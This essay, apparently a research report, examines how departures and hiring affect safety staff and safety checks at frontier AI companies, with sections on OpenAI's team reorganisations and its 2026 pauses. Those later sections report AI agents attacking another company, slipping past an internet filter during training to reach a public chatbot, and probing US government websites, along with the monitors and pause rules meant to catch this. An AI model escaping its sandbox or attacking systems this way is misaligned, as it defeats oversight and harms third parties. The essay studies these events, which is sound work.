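The share of safety-minded people at a company can fall quickly through hiring, even if they leave no faster than anyone else. If a company of 100 people, 30 of them safety-minded, doubles in size within a year without anyone leaving, and 15% of its recruits are safety-minded, their share falls from 30% to 22.5%.

If 10% of each group leaves, 27 of the 30 safety-minded staff stay, along with 63 of the other 70. The company then has 90 people and must hire 110 to reach 200. About 16.5 of the recruits are safety-minded, which brings the safety-minded total to 43.5, or 21.75% of the company.

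If safety-minded staff instead leave at 30% while everyone else still leaves at 10%, only 21 safety-minded staff stay. The company hires 116 people, 17.4 of them safety-minded, and ends the year with 38.4 safety-minded staff, or 19.2% of the company.

So the share falls by more than eight percentage points even if safety-minded staff leave at the same rate as everyone else. Tripling their departure rate lowers it by another two and a half points. In this example hiring matters more than selective departures, but the result depends on how fast the company grows. The next table changes only the growth rate, using Zeki's rates for DeepMind and Anthropic in the second and fourth rows.

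| Growth in a year | Safety-minded share if everyone leaves at 10% | Share if safety-minded staff leave at 30% | Difference due to selective attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 23.4% | 5.1 points |
| 27% | 25.6% | 21.6% | 4.0 points |
| 100% | 21.75% | 19.2% | 2.55 points |
| 152% | 20.4% | 18.3% | 2.0 points |

In a company that isn't growing, most of the harm to safety culture comes from selective attrition. At DeepMind's rate of growth, hiring and selective attrition matter about equally. At Anthropic's rate, hiring matters far more, so a company can change a lot even if very few people leave unhappy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to be aware of this. A source told Axios that he had expressed concern about recruits coming for the money and not the mission.

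A company could prevent the fall by recruiting more safety-minded people. The company in the example would need about a third of its recruits to be safety-minded to stay at 30% after doubling and losing safety-minded staff at the higher rate. If it kept doubling and only 15% of its recruits were safety-minded, the share would fall towards 15% if everyone left at the same rate, and towards 13% if safety-minded staff left at the higher rate.

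The number of safety-minded staff matters as well as their share. It rises in both versions of the doubling example, from 30 to about 44 in the first and 38 in the second, and a larger team can test more models. But in the second version nearly half of them are new, and the company has lost nine of the people who remember why it adopted a given rule.

Nobody outside these companies knows what fraction of recruits is safety-minded. Job adverts are a poor guide because, as the research group Epoch AI points out, one listing may produce ten hires or none. The fraction is probably falling, since few people choose software sales out of concern about human extinction, and AI companies now have sales, marketing and design staff in similar proportions to large technology firms, according to SignalFire.

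Hilton's figures imply that alignment researchers made up about 10% of OpenAI in 2022. According to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people working on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Her article, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, appeared in March 2026. The two percentages cover different companies and define safety work differently, so the gap between them can't measure the decline, though it is about as large as dilution would produce.

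### What happens in other organisations

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations end up with similar people through attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, employers pick applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider thought this similarity made an organisation comfortable but also put it at risk, because people who think alike may all miss the same change in their surroundings.

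In 1998 he and three colleagues tested the idea on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations, using a personality questionnaire. Managers in the same organisation were more alike than chance would explain. But the researchers measured each manager only once, so they couldn't tell whether the similarity came from attrition or from hiring similar people to begin with, and the same question is open for AI companies.

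Studies that follow people over time are more useful on this point. Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues combined many of them in 2005 and found that employees whose values matched their organisation's were less likely to want to quit (a correlation of −0.35), but the link with actually quitting was weaker (−0.14).

Elections come close to an experiment on why staff leave, because they change a government agency's leaders while its permanent staff remain. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis (2021) studied US federal personnel records from 1988 to 2011. Senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially early in a president's term and in agencies whose outlook was far from the new president's. The study also found hints that officials one level down stayed longer, hoping for promotion into the empty posts. Something similar happened at OpenAI,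 where Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems when Heidecke left.

That study measured the political outlook of agencies, not of individual officials. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023) matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations, which let them compare Democrats and Republicans in the same service. Nobody can yet make this comparison at AI companies. Political appointees came and went with each president, but career civil servants showed no such cycle. Most of those who disliked the new leadership stayed, and their work may have suffered. Contracts overran their budgets by more when the official in charge belonged to the party opposing the president's, and the researchers thought low morale was the most likely reason.

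The two studies suggest that disagreement drives out senior people much more than junior ones. The same may be true at AI companies, but civil servants have secure jobs and good pensions, and they know a president will be gone in at most eight years. A safety researcher with an offer from a rival has less reason to wait, so disagreement probably causes more turnover at AI companies than in the civil service.

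### Where leavers go

Many staff who leave go to a rival. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI, according to Zeki's figures in Nolan. In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as from Anthropic to OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost eleven to one in Anthropic's favour. Part of the imbalance is due to company size, because a large company has more staff who could move to a small one than the reverse.

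Several prominent safety researchers have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike joined Anthropic weeks after resigning from OpenAI and wrote that he would "continue the superalignment mission" there, as Fortune (2024) reported. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how chatbots should respond to users in mental distress, later joined Anthropic's alignment team, according to Field, in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic*. Scandinaro moved in the other direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI, in February 2026.

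Others start companies. Ilya Sutskever, who had led superalignment with Leike, founded Safe Superintelligence. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as OpenAI's head of safety systems, co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. She left it in the summer of 2026, and Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to build their successors. People who leave safety jobs may therefore return to the same company to do work that many safety researchers regard as dangerous, though they may bring their worries about safety with them.

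A smaller number go where they can check or regulate the companies. Paul Christiano led OpenAI's alignment team until 2021, when he founded the Alignment Research Center. Its model-testing group became METR, an independent evaluator. He then ran AI safety work at a US government institute and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and then DeepMind before he became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, founded an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

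Christiano's career shows why a departure rate can mislead. In a table of OpenAI's staff, he appears only as a departure in 2021. He then helped create an organisation that tests the company's models, and he later gained a vote on the company's governing board, which gives him more formal power than an alignment researcher has. This took five years, and few people who leave will manage anything similar.

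Kokotajlo turned to forecasting and campaigning. In August 2024, he and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, wrote to a California state senator that OpenAI's objections to a proposed AI safety law did "not seem in good faith". A few former staff leave the field altogether. Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that he hoped to study poetry.

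No one has published a count of how many safety-minded staff take each route when they leave. Journalists are more likely to cover those who join a famous rival or speak to the press, so quiet moves into universities, unrelated technology jobs or early retirement are probably more common than these examples suggest.

### The founding of Anthropic

The largest known exit of safety-minded staff was at the end of 2020 and in early 2021, when a group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Howie Lempel, who had no inside knowledge of OpenAI, later used public profiles to compile a list of thirteen people, including one consultant. The list includes Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research; Daniela Amodei, the vice-president of safety and policy; Chris Olah, who led interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model; Jack Clark, the policy director; and Tom Brown, who had led the engineering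 of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model.

Hilton disputed the common claim that OpenAI's alignment researchers left for Anthropic. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none had gone to Anthropic. Lempel accepted those facts but thought they understated the loss. Christiano, the team's leader, had left for other work, and both Amodeis had overseen or helped to direct safety research without belonging to the team. The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could keep most of this small team while losing much of the senior management that had protected it.

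Hilton says that most interpretability research at OpenAI stopped after the split, even though several members of Olah's team stayed. But alignment research recovered in numbers, from seven people to about 30 by 2022, partly because the company recruited Leike to lead it. Kokotajlo was another replacement, and both he and Leike had left by the middle of 2024.

One view is that this exit created a more careful company. In a 2023 interview, Dario Amodei said the founders believed that making models bigger would keep making them more capable, but that size alone would not give them good values. Their own company let them act on both beliefs without having to persuade anyone. Anthropic finished an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. It published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities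 before OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which soon published their own. Anthropic also gave people who left later a place to continue safety research with access to the best models, which Leike could not have found at a university.

The opposing view is that Anthropic's founders added a competitor. They took with them the engineer behind GPT-3 and several of the researchers who had worked out how performance improves with model size, so the new company could build frontier models almost at once. By 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was reorganising its leadership in the hope of overtaking Anthropic in sales to businesses, according to a source quoted by Axios. Holding Claude back in 2022 also achieved little by itself. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the race began anyway, and Anthropic released Claude the following March.

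Both views can be right, and it is hard to know what would have happened if the group had stayed. They might have slowed OpenAI down, or lost the same arguments that Leike says he lost in 2024. Anthropic probably didn't cause the race, since Google was already a competitor and other companies would have entered the market after ChatGPT. But Anthropic has been at the front of the race, and a company that is winning the leader's customers puts more pressure on the leader than one in third place. The case for leaving therefore depends on whether Anthropic's example and research have done more to make its rivals careful than its competition has done to make them hurry.

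### When safety staff gather at one company

When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's staff become more cautious on average and OpenAI's less so. It isn't obvious whether this makes AI development safer overall. Fortune suggested in 2024 that distrust of Sam Altman was helping Anthropic to recruit, which gives every company a commercial reason to protect its safety reputation. But the moves could still increase the overall risk, because one careless company is enough to cause a catastrophe.

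How safety staff are spread across companies can affect the overall risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of two companies has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with no safety staff, 4% with ten and 2% with twenty. The first ten reduce the risk most because they catch the most obvious problems. The chance of at least one disaster is about 8% if each company has ten, but about 12% if all twenty work at one company, because the other then has no safety staff.

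If the second company ignores its safety staff, its risk stays at 10% whoever works there. Splitting the twenty staff evenly then gives an overall risk of about 14%, while putting them all at the first company gives 12%, so moving to the more careful employer is better. For a researcher deciding whether to leave, knowing whether her current company listens to her matters more than knowing which company is better.

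Safety staff may be less concentrated than the stories about Leike and Vallone suggest. If OpenAI has about 200 of the 373 safety staff in Olson's count and xAI has two or three, as Mentat reports, then Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them. But OpenAI may define safety work more broadly. The counts also leave out people in other jobs who worry about safety, such as Coxon. Anthropic, which was founded by people who left OpenAI over safety, probably has many more like him.

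Concentration is also risky because people who agree with each other are less likely to notice a shared mistake. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink at all the leading companies, where staff have strong incentives to conclude that it would be best for humanity if their own employer won. A safety researcher surrounded by other safety researchers may find that conclusion especially easy to accept.

An uneven distribution of researchers also matters less if good methods spread. If Anthropic publishes a technique for catching deceptive models, OpenAI can use it without employing the inventor, although published work can't replace someone who tests a particular model before release. Google DeepMind, however, has become more restrictive about publishing. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had imposed a six-month delay on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, and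 that work exposing weaknesses in its products had become harder to publish.

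## What a company's safety checks lose when staff leave

An AI company that loses a safety researcher can usually hire another, who may be running the same tests within weeks. But it could take years before executives trust her enough to delay a release on her advice. The number of safety staff is therefore a poor measure of how well the company's checks work.

### What goes with the person

Few safety staff can delay a release. In July 2024 OpenAI's safety staff lost Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, when the company moved him from head of preparedness to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role who was "empowered at all".

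His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had the title at once, but authority also depends on a track record. Executives are more willing to delay a launch for someone whose earlier warnings turned out to be right, and a new head hasn't given any yet. At a company with four big releases a year, building that record might take a year or two. Candela held the post for about eight months, then became what he called an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare.

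A company can depend less on anyone's standing if it makes stopping the default. Under rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, an automated monitor alerts the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. A new engineer could follow that rule, but it is much harder to write one for questions of judgement, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep doing so afterwards.

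Staff who leave also take knowledge of what the company promised and what it has already tested. A newcomer can read the published promises in a day or two, but may not learn which ones anybody is keeping. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that even inside the company "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. In April 2025 OpenAI issued a new version of its Preparedness Framework that dropped a promise to test models after extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety there, objected publicly, although he liked the new version overall. His knowledge was still useful, but he could only criticise the finished document, while an employee could have contested the draft, as one perhaps did.

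Some of what staff know is never written down. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads had lost the ability to make a material code-named Fogbank. The agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Recovering the ability cost $69 million and contributed to a delay of about a year. Similarly, an AI tester may know from experience when a low score reflects a badly built test rather than a weak model. She can pass on much of this knowledge by working alongside her successor for a month, but not if she resigns suddenly.

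The capacity to do routine work comes back fastest, because a company with money can recruit, as OpenAI did after Anthropic's founders left. But staff also need computing power, and OpenAI never gave its Superalignment team the 20 per cent of the company's computing power it had promised, according to a Fortune report cited in The Obsolete Newsletter. Replacements hired in a hurry may also do less than the people they replace. Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner studied nurses' strikes in New York State from 1984 to 2004 and found that deaths in hospital were about 18 per cent higher among patients admitted during a strike. Hospitals that brought in substitute nurses did no better than those that didn't.

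Hiring does even less to restore colleagues' belief that leaders will listen to them. When Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, resigned in October 2024, he wrote to staff that some had thanked him for being willing to raise concerns. He thought they were assuming that speaking up would hurt them and that only certain people could do it. He told them that the consequences were usually milder than they expected and that they had an obligation to speak. If his colleagues had relied on him to ask awkward questions, the questions might have stopped after he left, even though nobody had forbidden them.

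In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors agree on a wrong answer. When one partner gave the right answer, people went along with the group about a quarter as often as they did without a partner. When the partner left the room partway through, errors rose, but less than when the partner stayed and began agreeing with the majority. Judging lines in front of strangers is very different from opposing a product launch, but the result suggests that a critic who stays and gives in could discourage colleagues more than one who leaves.

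Leaders can also damage this belief by dismissing people. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three deny misconduct and believe they were punished for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. Their open letter describes former colleagues as "afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three are in dispute with OpenAI, so they aren't neutral witnesses to the mood there. But even a justified dismissal could make colleagues afraid to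 speak, because those who haven't seen the evidence have to guess the real reason for it.

Finally, the company loses people who might have taken senior posts later. In May 2024 OpenAI set up a safety committee that included five of its technical leaders. By the following April, three of them, Mądry, John Schulman and Lilian Weng, had left the company or their safety roles. Schulman, who became alignment lead after Jan Leike resigned, left in August 2024. Experience takes years to build, so the quick way to fill such a gap is to hire from a rival. OpenAI did this when it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run preparedness, which left Anthropic with one fewer experienced person.

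### How one departure leads to others

Suppose a company has ten safety reviewers, and each will leave once a certain number of colleagues have left. One has a threshold of 0, so he leaves whatever the others do. The rest have thresholds of 1 through 9. After he leaves, the reviewer with a threshold of 1 leaves too. Two have now left, so the reviewer with a threshold of 2 follows, and this continues until all ten are gone.

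If the second reviewer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first reviewer still leaves, but nobody will follow just one colleague, so the other nine stay. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published this kind of calculation in 1978, using the example of a hundred people deciding whether to riot.

The two teams are almost equally discontented, with average thresholds of 4.5 and 4.6, so a staff survey would probably miss the difference. The nine who stay in the second team could still leave. If a rival hires even the most contented of them, two people have gone, which is enough for both reviewers with a threshold of 2 to leave. That brings the total to four, and the rest follow. A pay rise for the most contented reviewer could have kept all nine if it stopped her from joining the rival. In the first team, the same pay rise would have kept at most her, but a manager could have kept all ten reviewers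 by persuading the first person to stay.

Replacing the first reviewer quickly might also keep the second from leaving if she is worried about doing two people's work, but it won't if she has concluded that her colleague knew something she didn't.

Will Felps and colleagues (2009) found evidence that quitting spreads. They studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a hospitality company. Employees were more likely to quit if their co-workers were looking for other jobs or had weaker ties to the workplace, even after the researchers allowed for the employees' own attitudes and circumstances. The link could partly reflect a shared cause, such as a bad manager who gives a whole branch reason to look elsewhere. Because the study measured co-workers' job searches, the spread may begin before anyone resigns. Daniel Kokotajlo's description of OpenAI staff "individually giving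 up" in 2024 is consistent with this kind of contagion, which doesn't require staff to coordinate.

Departures also change the balance of opinion among the people who remain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this "evaporative cooling" in a 2007 essay, after a physics technique that cools trapped atoms by letting the most energetic ones escape. One of his examples was a group that wrongly predicted a great flood and expected a flying saucer to rescue them first. He argued that when a failed prophecy or similar event shakes a group, the doubters leave first. They had been restraining the true believers, so the group becomes more extreme even if nobody in it changes their mind. Yudkowsky concluded that groups should tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified.

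In a hypothetical release meeting, ten people estimate the chance that a model will cause serious harm. Their answers are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8, 15 and 30 per cent, an average of 7. If the two people with the highest estimates resign, the average falls to about 3. The colleague who said 8 is now the most worried of those left, and may start to wonder whether she is overreacting.

The effect can be reversed inside a safety team. The most diplomatic members may get the best job offers and leave, and product managers may find those who stay easier to dismiss. Yudkowsky argued from examples and didn't measure the effect, and no one seems to have tracked opinions at an AI company before and after many staff left.

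### Measured effects in other organisations

Across many kinds of business, companies with higher turnover tend to perform somewhat worse. Tae-Youn Park and Jason Shaw combined 110 samples in 2013 and found a modest correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance. The correlation was the same for people who chose to leave, but close to zero for people their employers had dismissed. A company's poor performance can also make people leave, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much damage departures do.

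Studies of nursing, where mistakes can kill, come closer to showing cause and effect. Ann Bartel and colleagues (2014) used records from American veterans' hospitals to compare the same nursing units over time. Patients went home sooner when nurses had spent longer on their unit. When an experienced nurse left, the unit did worse than the loss of her skill would explain, because the team also had to reorganise and absorb a newcomer. Even an equally qualified replacement would not have made up the whole loss.

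Yaa Akosa Antwi and John Bowblis (2018) studied nursing homes in California. Fewer nurses quit when local unemployment is high, so the researchers used changes in unemployment to isolate differences in turnover unrelated to how well a home was run. A rise of ten percentage points in turnover led to about 2.2 more faults per inspection, an increase of 19 per cent. A simple comparison of homes suggested an increase of only 1 per cent. Their method assumes that unemployment affects care only through turnover, which may not be quite true, since homes can also choose from better applicants in a slump.

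This kind of study would be hard to repeat at OpenAI or Anthropic, because AI testers don't have patients and a team might catch only one serious problem a year. But the nursing results are a reason to doubt that returning to the old headcount restores the old standard of safety checks.

Keeping unhappy staff also has drawbacks. In Jörg Spenkuch and colleagues' study of American civil servants, political disagreement between procurement officers and the president raised cost overruns by about 8 per cent, so a usual overrun of $100,000 would become about $108,000. A safety reviewer who has stopped believing in her employer may also do her job slightly worse, and a bonus that persuades her to stay won't necessarily change that.

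### OpenAI's successive safety teams

OpenAI reorganised four safety-related teams between 2024 and 2026. It formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike said that safety had lost priority to products, as The National reported in *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024). OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research.

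A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, called it wildly irresponsible to disband the team less than a year after launching it. It also argued that if the work had become unnecessary, both men could have moved to equally prestigious jobs making OpenAI's models more capable. That is a fair reason to think they didn't consider the problem solved, but it is weaker evidence about whether the researchers who stayed could do the work just as well in other teams.

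Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for very powerful AI. He wrote that neither was, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left in October 2024 to do independent policy research, partly because the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him. OpenAI offered to support his new work. The team's economists moved under the chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and its other members went to various teams. Brundage was also handing some projects to a new group, Mission Alignment.

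OpenAI disbanded that group in early 2026, so any of his projects still there needed a third team within about sixteen months. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, cites OpenAI's description of the team's work to keep the company's systems safe and in line with human values. But another version of the same TechCrunch story, quoted on the website Ftrain, describes a team that explained the company's mission to the public and employees. If the second description is more accurate, closing the team probably removed no test and nobody with the power to delay a model. OpenAI moved the members to other teams, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, left that summer.

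OpenAI's Preparedness team, which began in late 2023, tested models for catastrophic capabilities. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work and that the Safety Advisory Group handled governance. Scandinaro was head of preparedness for about five months in 2026.

OpenAI denies the Financial Times report that it then disbanded the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the report and said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head. The two sides may mean different things by "team", but OpenAI has not named anyone who now does Scandinaro's old job across all the risks.

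According to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the change as "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development. The company gave a similar explanation when it closed Superalignment two years earlier.

There is a good case for such integration. TNW points out that a central risk team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and that its members sit far from the engineers who know the model best. A biologist who works beside those engineers can hear about a problem months before a formal review, while it is still easy to fix.

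A safety specialist may also end up reporting to someone whose main task is to launch the product. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident investigators recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements and waivers to an independent authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Dividing safety work by subject can also leave gaps. If a model has moderate hacking skill and moderate ability to improve itself, someone who saw both results might worry, while specialists who each saw only one might not. OpenAI avoids some of these problems because its specialists answer to a head of safety, but her department is part of the research organisation that builds the models.

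### The slowdown and pause of 2026

OpenAI still held a model back within days of the reported change to Preparedness, which is some evidence that losing these teams had not badly weakened its checks. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

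OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of the company's models to do so.

TNW observed that the restraint came in August, after the team most likely to produce it had gone in July. By OpenAI's own account, however, it had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face attack, which was before the reported change. The tests that caused alarm about Astra took place about a week after the change, so members of the old team had probably helped to design them.

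Rules also stay in effect after the people who wrote them leave. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, when Mądry was in charge. Part of the credit for the August slowdown may belong to people who had moved on long before. The harm from losing them might appear only when the rules need rewriting, and OpenAI has now begun rewriting them.

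Astra was also an easy case. The public already knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found that all the frontier companies were talking about "pacing" their work. Even a weak internal check might have held back a model under those conditions. Holding one back would be much harder if the test result were borderline, a rival were launching the following week and the press weren't paying attention.

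The September pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case, a written argument for why the training was safe, had assumed this couldn't happen. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other work involving tools on its most capable models. Because the assumption was written down, whoever was on duty could more easily see that the argument no longer held.

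Outside pressure may also have contributed. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. Lawmakers were already pressing AI companies to slow down.

The comparison with earlier months doesn't clearly support either side. The Hugging Face attack happened while Preparedness still had its own head, so having the team intact didn't prevent it. OpenAI also reacted faster in September than it had in the spring, when staff noticed agents exchanging messages but didn't understand what it meant. But by September it had expanded its automated monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. Better monitoring could have made up for the loss of experienced staff, or it could have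 hidden the effects of losing them.

To separate the two, a researcher would need OpenAI's internal records of warnings from before and after the departures, including how long each warning took to reach someone who could act and whether it changed a decision. In August, TNW suggested a rougher test, whether OpenAI would announce its next pause or someone else would discover it. OpenAI announced the September pause itself. But the report that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website came from an outside evaluator, Transluce, and OpenAI had not confirmed this when it stopped training.

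## What safety-minded staff can achieve by staying

Departures can weaken a company's safety checks for years, which is a reason for safety-minded staff to stay. But staying helps only if leaders act on what these staff tell them, or if the staff's own work makes the models safer. People who have thought hard about the choice disagree about how often either happens.

### The case for staying

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagined an AI company that largely ignores the danger of its models working against it, but employs ten people who take that danger seriously. He thought they could substantially reduce the risk if they chose precautions that cost little and made almost no work for other teams. By the same reasoning, each extra person adds less. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving companies that have very few safety staff, but he thought one more safety-minded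 person at Anthropic would make much less difference, because many people there would already try to adopt sensible precautions.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, argues that researchers inside these companies can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders can, and that people who write the rules for releasing a model can talk to those who will have to follow them. It also argues that someone whose job is specifically to reduce risk, such as by protecting a model from theft, can do good even if the company as a whole makes the world more dangerous.

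Many people also stay because they think a replacement would care less. This is plausible for safety jobs, which 80,000 Hours describes as very hard to fill, so the company might hire someone less careful or leave the post empty for months. Engineers who build more powerful models similarly excuse their work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this argument weak. The company presumably hired the engineer because it expected better work than the next applicant would do, so if the work is harmful, the engineer's skill adds to the harm and is a reason to leave.

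The last argument for staying is that safety-minded staff may be needed in an emergency. AI companies increasingly use models internally before the public hears of them, so employees will probably be the first to see signs of a serious danger. If everyone who worries about such dangers has left, the remaining employees may miss the signs or not want to recognise them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 despite holding views that would lead many people to refuse a job there. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He joined because he thought he could help design Claude's character. He also thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, but he didn't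 consider that decisive, because he knew people doing good safety work at companies he trusted less.

### The case against staying

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the opposite advice. Its author always tells engineers not to work at a frontier AI company, even on safety, arguing that most safety work at these companies either helps them build more powerful models or gives them an excuse to do so. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

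80,000 Hours accepts that example but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall. Nobody has a good way to measure the net effect. A technique that makes models more obedient might prevent an accident in 2027 but also cause a model that nobody can control to arrive a month sooner. People who agree that both would happen could still disagree about which effect is larger.

Respected safety researchers also make their employer look more trustworthy. Carlsmith accepted that joining Anthropic would have this effect. Before he started, he published his disagreements with the company at length, partly so that readers wouldn't take his joining as full approval. Few employees do this, so outsiders who see only that a company employs well-known safety researchers may assume that all of them are satisfied.

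Critics also think insiders overrate their influence. The forum post points out that an employee who wanted to steer a company would have to reach a powerful position without adopting the company's outlook, then push against its financial interests and survive the reaction. It also argues that nobody joining at the time could slow the development of superhuman AI from inside. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed a public attack and an automated alarm, so they are little evidence of what one worried employee could do.

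Even precautions that take little effort may be harder to introduce than Shlegeris supposed. A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost anything useful changes some colleague's work, because production systems are complicated and even getting information means bothering other people. The commenter thought ten well-chosen people might achieve something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't. Shlegeris imagined the ten getting 3 per cent of the company's computing power, while the commenter estimated about 0.3 per cent for a typical group. If the commenter is right, ten people would still be better than none, but they would need political as well as technical skill.

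The forum post gives three objections to staying at a company in case an emergency arises. Companies keep their most sensitive information for senior people, so a recent recruit may never see the crucial evidence. An employee who raises a public alarm will probably lose access to sensitive work, so she can do it only once and may wait too long for the perfect moment. The evidence also may not be clear enough to convince anyone outside the company. Staff may also fail to understand what they are seeing, as happened at OpenAI in May 2026.

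Finally, people who stay may come to think like their colleagues. For this reason, some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted for its guide warned against working at AI companies. 80,000 Hours notes that staff will mostly be honest when they praise their company's plans, but that they work there partly because they believe in those plans. It recommends keeping friends and sources of ideas outside the company and staying financially able to quit. 80,000 Hours has ties to the industry itself. It discloses in a footnote that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

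People can't easily tell whether this has happened to them. Suppose an engineer put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent when she joined and puts it at 5 per cent three years later. She may have learned that the safeguards are better than she expected, or she may have absorbed her colleagues' optimism. Writing down at the start what evidence would change her mind would help her tell the difference. Carlsmith published his main views before he joined, so other people can at least see whether they change.

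These arguments favour staying most clearly for someone with a specific task that reduces risk and that few others at the company could do. They are much weaker for an engineer who builds frontier models and hopes to be a good influence on colleagues. 80,000 Hours suggests that staff can act as a company's "conscience", especially in a small firm, but thinks this shouldn't be a main reason for taking the job, since such efforts often make no difference and can backfire.

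### How leaders tame a dissenter

The best-known account of private objections failing is James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, while the United States went to war in Vietnam. He asked what had become of the officials who doubted the policy. Many of them had voiced their doubts, and their colleagues had made them feel at home, which he called "the domestication of dissenters".

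George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, became the in-house devil's advocate. Before each escalation of the war, his colleagues invited him to argue against it, and the escalation went ahead. Thomson assumed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right and that the others felt they had given the opposing case a fair hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson himself enjoyed being called his boss's "favorite dove".

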